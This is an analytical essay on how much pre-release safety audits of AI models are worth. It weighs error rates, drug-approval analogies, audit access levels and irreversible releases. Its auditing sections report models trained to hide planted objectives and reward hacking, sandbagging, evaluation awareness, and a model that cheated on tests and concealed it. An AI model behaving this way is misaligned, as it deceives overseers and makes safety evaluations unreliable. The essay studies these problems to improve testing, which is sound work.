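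The pass mark does not have to be exact. At a prior of 5 per cent, requiring five harmful outputs instead of four reduces the value only from 47.5 to 44.9. The same holds in Grieve's main example, a trial of a drug for restless legs with 64 patients in each group. If a false positive counts three times as much as a false negative, the best error rates are 3.6 per cent for false positives and 15.3 per cent for false negatives. Keeping the conventional 2.5 per cent for false positives would raise the weighted error by only about 3 per cent. A developer gains much more from getting the rough size of *p* and *L* right than from refining the pass mark.

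### Combining two tests

A developer can also change the balance of errors by commissioning a second test. If it holds the system when either test raises a flag, a dangerous system is released only if both tests miss it, but a safe one has two chances of a false alarm. If it holds the system only when both tests raise a flag, false alarms become rare but misses become more common. The next table uses two tests, each with the original sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9, and assumes that their errors are independent. The values again leave out the cost of testing.

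| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Value at *p* = 2% | Value at *p* = 5% | Value at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 20% | 10% | 80.6 | 66.5 | 43.0 |
| Hold if either flags | 4% | 19% | 77.9 | 73.2 | 65.3 |
| Hold only if both flag | 36% | 1% | 83.3 | 59.9 | 20.7 |

The two rules lead to different decisions only when one test flags the system and the other passes it. This split result multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.8, whichever test came first. If the prior probability of danger is 5 per cent, a split result raises it to 8.6 per cent, and the developer should hold the release. If the prior is 2 per cent, a split result raises it to 3.5 per cent, and the developer should release the system. The two rules are equally good at a prior of about 2.9 per cent.

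Running the tests one after the other saves money. Under the "either" rule, the second test is needed only if the system passes the first, and under the "both" rule, only if the first test flags it. At a prior of 2 per cent, the first test flags about 11 per cent of systems, so under the "both" rule a second test priced at 2 adds only about 0.2 to the average cost.

Two tests can be worth running when one is not. At a prior of 0.5 per cent, a single flag should not stop a release, but it should prompt a second test, because two flags raise the probability of danger to 24 per cent. Testing under the "both" rule is worth 95.1 before costs, compared with 90 for releasing untested, and the tests cost about 2.2 on average. Pairing also helps the weak test from earlier, which has a sensitivity of 0.4. At a prior of 10 per cent, two passes from independent tests of that quality lower the probability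 of danger to 4.7 per cent, just low enough for release. The pair is worth 4.5 before costs of about 3.7, so it is barely worth buying.

These gains depend on the two results being independent, meaning that among dangerous systems, and separately among safe ones, the first result does not help predict the second. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes how to check this in medicine. Researchers measure the second test's sensitivity and specificity separately in patients who tested positive on the first and in those who tested negative, and see whether the figures match. It adds that hardly anyone does this. Two AI auditors who use similar prompts may well miss the same dangers, and the second audit would then add much less than the table implies.

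### The example of drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar decision, and economists have tried to use data to estimate the best error rates for them. The main attempt is *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), on the US Food and Drug Administration. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), describes the method and gives results for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States.

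The analysis is based on a hypothetical trial in which half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects. Approving a useless drug is a Type I error, and rejecting a good one is a Type II error. For AI, a Type I error corresponds to a miss, because a harmful product reaches the public, and a Type II error corresponds to a false alarm. By convention, a useless drug must have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of approval. The trial's designers then recruit enough patients to have a good chance, often 80 per cent, of recognising a drug that works.

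Montazerhodjat and Lo instead choose the approval standard and the number of patients together to minimise the expected harm to patients. They use national figures on the adverse effects of medical treatment to set the harm of a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, where 1 is death. The harm of withholding a good drug is the severity of the disease, which they calculate from deaths and years lived with disability. They multiply both harms by the number of people with the disease. They also count harm done by the trial itself, because some participants take a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for a good one. They assume an even chance that the drug works.

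| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The best false-alarm rate is about eleven times the conventional one for pancreatic cancer and half the conventional one for prostate cancer. Someone dying of an untreatable disease loses little by trying a useless drug, but a great deal by missing a good one or waiting for a large trial. The 2019 version reaches the same conclusion, with ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

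The results depend heavily on the prior probability that a drug works. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raise that probability from 50 to 60 per cent for a pancreatic cancer drug, the best false-approval rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. Regulators have been slow to give up a fixed limit on false approvals. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's new draft guidance lets some trials do without the usual limit, but only in specific contexts, with the agency's agreement and a justification of the design's performance in other terms.

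A single acceptable miss rate for all AI systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others, because the benefits of release and the possible harm vary so much. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs a much lower miss rate than one that might give bad tax advice.

The tolerance for risk in the pancreatic cancer result does not apply to AI. The patients who might suffer from a bad drug are the same people who would benefit from a good one, and they can decide whether to take it. With AI, much of the harm may fall on people who never used the system or agreed to the risk, such as the victims of a cyber attack. The eagerness of a developer or its users for a release doesn't show how much risk those people would accept. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others should advise the FDA on how harmful each type of error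 would be, while the agency keeps the final decision so that no group can manipulate the result. An equivalent board for AI would need members who represent people who neither build nor use the systems.

Harm also scales differently for AI systems than for drugs. With drugs, the harm from both kinds of error grows with the number of patients, so for diseases with more than about 200,000 patients, the best false-approval rate hardly depends on how common the disease is. The benefits of an AI system also tend to grow with its use, but one user with a dangerous capability might injure millions of people. Restricting a system to a few customers can therefore remove most of *B* without reducing *L* in proportion.

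Finally, the drug analysis could use national statistics for the harm on each side, but AI has no comparable statistics. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a similar calculation for cyber attacks, estimating how much harm a model would add under different conditions of release. Using its figures for June 2026, public access to the most advanced models exceeds the proposed limit on acceptable harm, and only use inside the company clearly falls below it. Access for vetted customers might also meet the limit if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked well enough. But the paper presents its dollar values as illustrative, and its stated next step is to replace its assumed probabilities with estimates based on past attacks and audited safeguards.

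## How often do tests of AI models give the wrong answer?

In the running example, we assume the test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. For most real tests of AI models, nobody has measured either rate.

Researchers would need a set of models they already knew to be dangerous to measure a test's sensitivity, and a set they knew to be safe to measure its specificity. Doctors can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy or a few years of follow-up, but AI researchers have no equivalent check. If a model passes its tests and causes no disaster within a year, it may have been safe, or perhaps nobody tried to misuse it. If a developer holds back a flagged model, nobody finds out whether it was dangerous.

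### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by training a model to misbehave in a specific way and seeing whether auditors who haven't been told about the flaw can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score instead of doing what the task intends. Three of four human teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent, which is too wide a range to be useful. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is little evidence of how often auditors would find other flaws.

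AuditBench itself is much larger, with 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are overt, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to their planted behaviours.

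The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model it was investigating and, in most configurations, use an extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. Success also varied widely with the type of training. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

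Success also depended on the model's behaviour. With chat alone, the agent recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but recognised one that deferred to users who were wrong in only 17. When the agent could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it recognised the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. An auditor's sensitivity therefore varies with the behaviour, and a buyer has to ask how well it detects a particular danger. Each method also did better than the other on one of the two behaviours, which illustrates why a second audit should use a different method from the first.

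The success rates are not quite sensitivities, however, because the agent assumed there was something to find and would have made ten guesses even about a harmless model. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark provides no false-alarm rate. It does show one way that false alarms can arise. One tool alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

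The missing false-alarm rate could determine whether such an audit is worth having. At the release threshold in the running example, a test's value before costs is 95 times the difference between its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. A test with a sensitivity of 35.5 per cent would be worth about 24 if its false-alarm rate were 10 per cent, and nothing if that rate were also 35.5 per cent.

Researchers could estimate how often auditors report flaws that aren't there by including models without planted flaws and counting how many the auditors flag. To be 95 per cent confident that auditors correctly clear at least 90 per cent of such models (a specificity of 0.9), researchers would need to include about 29 of them and see none flagged. They would also have to decide what counts as a false alarm, since ordinary models have faults of their own. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's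 existing faults, so their agent could have found a real problem and still failed to name the planted one.

A test can understate a model's ability if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team submitted five models and another had to identify any that scored at least 10 percentage points below their real ability. One model underperformed on a broad range of tasks and another on only a few. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that black-box access, which means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

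It is unclear whether natural flaws are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Planting a flaw through brief, specialised training changes a small part of the model in ways that researchers can often interpret. A flaw that emerges over the whole course of training may leave fainter traces. Auditors in these experiments also know that there is a flaw to find, whereas a real auditor may be examining a harmless model.

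But natural flaws can also be obvious. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests fairly openly, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably also do better. Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are mild, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well tests detect dangerous skills, such as designing a biological weapon.

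### Why tests miss dangers

A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If the model fails a task, the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform at its best.

AuditBench shows how much elicitation matters even when access stays the same. Its best tool, text completion, has the model continue raw text instead of answering in a conversation. When the agent had to write the text itself, it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of its runs and did no better than with chat alone. It reached 58 per cent only when a second AI model wrote a variety of prompts for it.

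Good elicitation takes time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, and usually can't design new tests, adapt existing ones or rerun those that failed. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

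Even a thorough test is misleading if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises a test or acts as if it did. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run at OpenAI. This awareness makes a pass less informative, because good behaviour during the test may not continue after release. It is not in itself a sign of danger, since a model may notice a test and still behave as usual.

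In at least one case, an outside evaluator could not reach a conclusion because the model was too aware that it was being tested. Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 but could not produce meaningful results for this reason. Anthropic reported in its system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model, that Opus 4.6 said it was in a test less often than Opus 4.5 did. However, other analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. A drop in how often models say they are being tested is therefore weak evidence that they have become less aware of it.

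METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, METR suspected that some troubling behaviours had escaped detection, and it recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, that model also showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

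How well outsiders can study whether a model recognizes a test depends partly on what the developer lets them read. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell a test from real use. The researchers had the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. Without that text, an auditor can't see whether a model mentions the test in its reasoning but not in its answer.

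The calculation in earlier sections allows only a pass or a flag, but Apollo's experience shows that a test can also be inconclusive. It would be a mistake to treat an inconclusive result as a pass because the test raised no flag. The developer has paid for the test, but its estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Unless it can get a better test, it must use that original estimate to decide whether to release the model or hold it.

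METR has also explained why an unusually clean result could be a bad sign. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI noticed and reported this, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the models might have learned to evade detection. If they had, a dangerous model would be about as likely as a safe one to get a clean result, so a clean result would barely change the probability of danger. METR thinks outsiders can't settle this with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

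### Errors in the yardstick

When METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the result also depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

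| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Cheating on a task doesn't show whether a model could do it properly, so scoring the attempt as either a success or a failure may be wrong. Leaving out these attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

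If a developer had promised to hold back any model with an estimated time horizon of more than 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual rule for scoring cheating, but not under either of the other ways of scoring it. Developers and auditors therefore need to agree on how to score cheating when they set a pass mark.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on what METR could have believed before the test than on the test itself.

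Tests can also mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects that people had checked for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those, or at least 16 per cent of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

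OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. Some tasks were too strict, and others were vague or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

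OpenAI uses results from coding tests in deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, although coding skill is not dangerous in itself. A test that rejects correct answers understates the model's ability, so a dangerous skill may go unnoticed. Scores are too high when a model copies answers or saw the problems in training, which can cause a false alarm. These errors may partly offset each other in an average score, but nobody can tell by how much without checking each task.

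OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after the benchmark came out, although many companies and researchers were using it. Far fewer people can inspect the private tests for biological or cyber dangers, so errors in those tests could last even longer.

### Detection rates and lag

Such an error matters more when developers release a series of increasingly capable systems, because tests that worked for one system may not be adequate for the next. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this process.

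Their model places all dangers on a single scale, and each test checks for danger at one level. The true danger of the newest system, *y*ₜ, rises over time. A test for a higher level than the system has reached always comes out negative, so the model has no false alarms. For lower levels, a function *r*(*y*) describes how readily the available tests detect danger around level *y*. The auditors' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

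If *y** is the level of danger that the auditors want to catch, the probability that they miss a system beyond it is:

P(miss) = exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), with the integral taken from *y** to *y*ₜ

The integral adds up the detection rate over the levels between the danger threshold and the system's true level. If the rate is a constant 0.5, testing catches 39 per cent of systems one unit past the threshold and 92 per cent of those five units past it. If the rate is a constant 2, testing catches 86 per cent of systems one unit past the threshold. Sensitivity is therefore lowest for systems that are only just dangerous enough to hold back from release.

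Bova and colleagues judge testing by its bias and lag. Bias is the average gap between estimated and true danger. If the detection rate *r* is constant, the bias settles at about 1/*r*, so a rate of 0.5 leaves the estimate about two units too low. Lag is the time between a system crossing the threshold and the first test result that reveals it.

Bova and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulations purely for illustration. The scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per period. The high detection rate is four times the low one.

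| Testing effort | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
| High rate throughout | Almost 0 | 0.5 periods |
| Low rate throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| High rate up to level 6, very low beyond | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Low rate up to level 6, very low beyond | 40% | 1.27 periods |

The average lag can mislead because it includes only the crossings that testers eventually detect. In the last row, it is shorter than when the low rate applies throughout, even though testing is worse. With few tests above level 6, testers never detect many of the crossings they would otherwise have caught late, so the average leaves out those long lags. If the threshold is well above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing is more than 80 per cent.

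In another simulation, competition leads developers to spend less and less on new tests. The estimates remain accurate at first because tests from better-funded years still cover the latest systems. Once the systems outgrow those tests, the bias increases abruptly, which in this simulation happens just past the danger threshold. A good record of past estimates could therefore give false confidence. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the level of current systems and harder tests for later ones. Spending it all on tests for current systems lets the bias grow over time, while spending it all on tests for a distant threshold means that nobody sees the danger approaching.

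*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) applied a similar approach to METR's data on long tasks. The simulations again produced substantial lags when budgets were tight. Bova recommends wider use of METR's statistical method, which reduces the lag by fitting a curve to a model's results. But fitting the curve requires data from difficult tasks, and METR had too little of it for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

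The simulations show how testing can fall behind, but not how far behind it is now. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but found it too difficult to infer real detection rates from them. The assumption that tests never overstate danger is also unrealistic, since METR's estimate of more than 270 hours could well be too high.

### What access and time can add

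The developer can improve an audit by giving the auditors more access to the model, more information about it, and more time, three factors that Charnock and colleagues distinguish. Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may let evaluators train the model further. White-box access lets them examine and change all of the model's internal activity.

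Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

- AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information. They consider it suitable for minor updates and models that pose little risk.
- AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, for models that are considerably more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, for the largest advances or when the release decision depends on the result.

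Charnock and colleagues would allow at least 20 working days for AL1 and AL2 and more than 20 for AL3. Actual audits have often been much shorter, some lasting less than a week, and they knew of no leading developer that had given outsiders more than 20 days. They also found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a leading company's closed model.

They argue that better access reduces both kinds of error. With it, evaluators can find dangers that don't appear in ordinary conversations, and have the time and context to check whether an alarming result is real. One kind of access can sometimes make up for a lack of another. For example, seeing the probabilities behind a model's answers lets evaluators get precise results from fewer samples, which helps if time is short. Extra documents are less useful on a tight deadline because evaluators have little time to read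 them.

The experiments with planted flaws only partly support the case for giving auditors deeper access. In AuditBench, tools that examined or changed a model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools, and on some models they did worse than chat alone. In the sandbagging experiment, however, black-box access was not enough. Deeper access gives auditors more methods, but it improves the audit only if they can use those methods well.

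A longer audit also delays release, which costs about 1.9 a week in the running example. Extending an audit from one week to four therefore costs about 5.8. At a prior of 5 per cent, each additional percentage point of sensitivity is worth 0.95, so the longer audit is worthwhile if it raises sensitivity by more than about six points. At a prior of 1 per cent, it would have to raise sensitivity by about 30 points. If the longer audit also produced fewer false alarms, the required improvement would be smaller in both cases.

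Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit can justify. It covers the company as well as the model, and at higher levels the auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Typical duration | What it can detect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Skills that require expert elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
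| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

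In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level that current practice had reached. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought the two highest levels would need further research. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. If the unit in the running example is a million dollars, a three-week audit at AAL-1 would cost at most $600,000 in fees but $5.8 million in delay. A developer that wants cheaper audits should therefore try to reduce the delay before negotiating the fee.

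The levels also affect how to read a report. An auditor at AAL-1 might state that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. A more skilled team might still find such evidence in three months. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that it reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure. This is stronger evidence of the company's honesty and care, but if the tests were badly designed, reproducing them would give the same wrong answer.

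Brundage and colleagues rank audits by what the auditors can see and do, but they don't estimate the sensitivity or specificity of any level. A buyer who pays for AAL-2 instead of AAL-1 can expect fewer errors, but nobody can yet say how many fewer. Researchers could find out by giving auditors models with and without planted flaws, and having some auditors work under AAL-1 conditions and others under AAL-2 conditions.

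## What changes when a release, or the test itself, cannot be undone?

A test is worth less if the developer can undo a bad release, because the developer can correct the mistake later. But testing can also have permanent effects. The delay may make the developer miss an opportunity that never returns, and a model may harm outsiders while auditors are examining it.

### Hosted models and published weights

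A company that hosts a model on its own computers can switch it off if something goes wrong. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards, and the company can't delete those copies.

Suppose the loss of 1,900 in the running example comes from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If the developer hosted the model instead, it would notice the danger and withdraw the model after a tenth of that loss, so *L* would be 190. The table compares the two cases, with all other figures unchanged.

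| Prior | Hosted: release untested | Hosted: test first | Published: release untested | Published: test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.2 | 85.4 | 60 | 78.6 |
| 5% | 85.5 | 81.6 | 0 | 64.5 |
| 10% | 71 | 75.2 | −100 | 41 |
| 20% | 42 | 62.4 | −300 | −6 |

At a prior of 5 per cent, the audit is worth 64.5 to a developer that plans to publish the weights, but a developer that plans to host the model does slightly better by releasing it untested. The model and the test are the same in both cases, so the audit is worth having in the first case only because publishing the weights cannot be undone.

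Testing is worthwhile at priors between 0.8 and 18.7 per cent if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, and between 7.4 and 68.8 per cent if it plans to host the model. The developer therefore needs more serious doubts about a hosted model to justify an audit. At a prior of 20 per cent, it should test a model that it plans to host, but hold one whose weights it plans to publish, without paying for a test.

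These results assume that the developer can withdraw the hosted model in time. At a prior of 5 per cent, the audit becomes worthwhile again if more than about 15 per cent of the full loss would occur before withdrawal. It also becomes worthwhile if the chance that withdrawal fails and the full loss follows is above about 6 per cent, for instance because thieves have copied the weights.

### Quasi-option value

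The general argument comes from two 1974 economics papers on land use, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. An owner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it is permanent. If the owner will learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, waiting has an advantage, called quasi-option value, that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out.

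Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as the difference between two expected values. For a release decision, the formula is:

quasi-option value = E[max(release, hold)] − max(E[release], E[hold])

The first term is the average outcome if the developer learns something and then chooses the better option. The second is the outcome if it must choose using only what it knows now. In the original example, at a prior of 5 per cent, the difference is 66.5, which equals the value of the test before subtracting its cost. Fisher shows that the same formula gives the value financial economists place on being able to postpone an investment.

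The earlier calculation of a test's value therefore already includes quasi-option value. A developer that added a further premium because its release was irreversible would count the same advantage twice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make a similar point about land in *Quasi-Option Value*. They describe quasi-option value as a correction for analysts who replace uncertain benefits with averages and forget that they can decide later, not as a separate benefit of preservation.

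Quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann stress that immediate development may be best even if it is irreversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if nobody can learn anything in the meantime. A developer that holds a model back for six months without studying it loses the benefits of an earlier release and may learn nothing.

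The few attempts to measure quasi-option value have produced very different results. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits properly. In a survey about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the value people placed on waiting a year to learn more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement, though the sample was only 158 people.

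Publishing weights is an all-or-nothing step, which is the simplest case for the theory. Economists disagree about how far the theory extends when people can choose how much of an irreversible activity to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution holds more widely than generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

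### Can society learn about harm without using AI?

Quasi-option value depends on information arriving before the irreversible step. Economists who apply the idea to AI disagree about whether it will.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors can each switch to a more productive technology. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that they harm learning. Society becomes more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

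In their numerical example, the prior probability that the technology is disastrous is 20 per cent, and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology would do more damage.

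Adoption is so slow partly because a year without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Under their assumptions, one such year lowers the prior from 20 to 19.2 per cent, and ten years lower it to 13.2 per cent. Passing the test in the running example would lower it to 5.3 per cent, as would 30 years without a disaster. No known test detects every kind of disaster that well, but the comparison shows how much time a good test could save.

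Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society can learn about harm only by using the technology. The more widely people use it, the more likely they are to discover any harm. His model has two periods. If adoption is reversible, society can adopt AI fully in the first period and abandon it in the second if harm appears. This is better than never adopting it if the prior is below:

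(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

Here *b* is the benefit in each period, *d* is the damage in each period if the technology is harmful, and δ is how much the second period counts relative to the first. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for the expected value leads to a plus.)

If *b* is 100 and *d* is 2,000, as in the running example, a harmful technology causes a net loss of 1,900 per period. Without learning, the threshold would be 5 per cent. If people can learn from use and both periods count equally, it rises to 9.5 per cent. If the prior probability of harm is 8 per cent, society should expect a loss in the first period but adopt the technology anyway, because people will learn from use whether to continue.

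Gans also finds reason for caution if adoption is irreversible. With the same figures, full adoption in the first period is best only if the prior is below about 2.6 per cent. At 5 per cent, the best first step is to adopt at half scale, which gives society a chance to discover harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent.

The next table shows how the chance to learn affects adoption in the first period of Gans's model. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without that chance, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

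| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists, possibly faster for pessimists |
| Without using it | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The papers therefore disagree mainly about whether society can discover harm without widespread use, and neither measures this. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk.

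Economists had the same disagreement about land in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann call learning "dependent" if it requires development and "independent" if it does not. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site contains enough oil, but biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was often more relevant to environmental harm. They also pointed out that, even when learning requires development, the right policy depends on how much development is needed. The oil company does not need to drill a hundred wells if one exploratory well settles the question.

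### Harms that appear late or all at once

Gans's assumption fits harms that become visible gradually as more people use a product. His example is a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but has broader effects on behaviour after release. A laboratory test might miss these effects because they depend on how large numbers of people respond. If the company can change the algorithm quickly, releasing it may be the best way to discover them.

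His argument applies less well to harms that appear late. If a product takes three years to weaken its users' skills, six months without complaints is almost no evidence that it is safe. Giving it to more people won't reveal the harm sooner, because each person's skills still take years to decline. By the time anyone notices, people may also depend on the product too much to give it up.

If the harm comes all at once, society learns of it only when the loss has already happened. Withdrawing a model after someone has used it to start an epidemic would prevent little of the loss, so *L* would be close to 1,900 even for a hosted model. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyber attacks, and his argument for speed does not apply to such catastrophes. He also thinks that learning in the laboratory may be the cheapest method and recommends making it more precise, which a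 better audit would do.

### Staged release as an alternative to an audit

A developer can also release a model to a few users first, keep the ability to withdraw it, and learn from how they use it. This can replace an audit only if the first release is likely to reveal the danger.

In the running example, suppose the first stage of a staged release costs 2 in delay and raises no false alarms. A dangerous model causes a loss of 190 if the first stage reveals the danger, and 1,900 if it does not. At a prior of 5 per cent, the value of a staged release is 85.5 times the probability that the first stage reveals the danger, minus 2. This value is 40.8 if the probability is 50 per cent and 66.4 if it is 80 per cent. The audit is worth 64.5, so the staged release is worth more if the probability is above about 78 per cent.

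Using both methods is better still. Auditing the model first, then using a staged release only if it passes, is worth about 76, assuming the first stage of the release has an 80 per cent chance of revealing any danger the audit missed. The combination is worth less if users tend to overlook the same dangers as auditors.

A short first stage will rarely reveal harms that take time to appear, and one malicious user may be enough to cause a sudden catastrophe. Restricting the first stage to trusted customers makes misuse less likely, but the trial then reveals less about how criminals would use the model.

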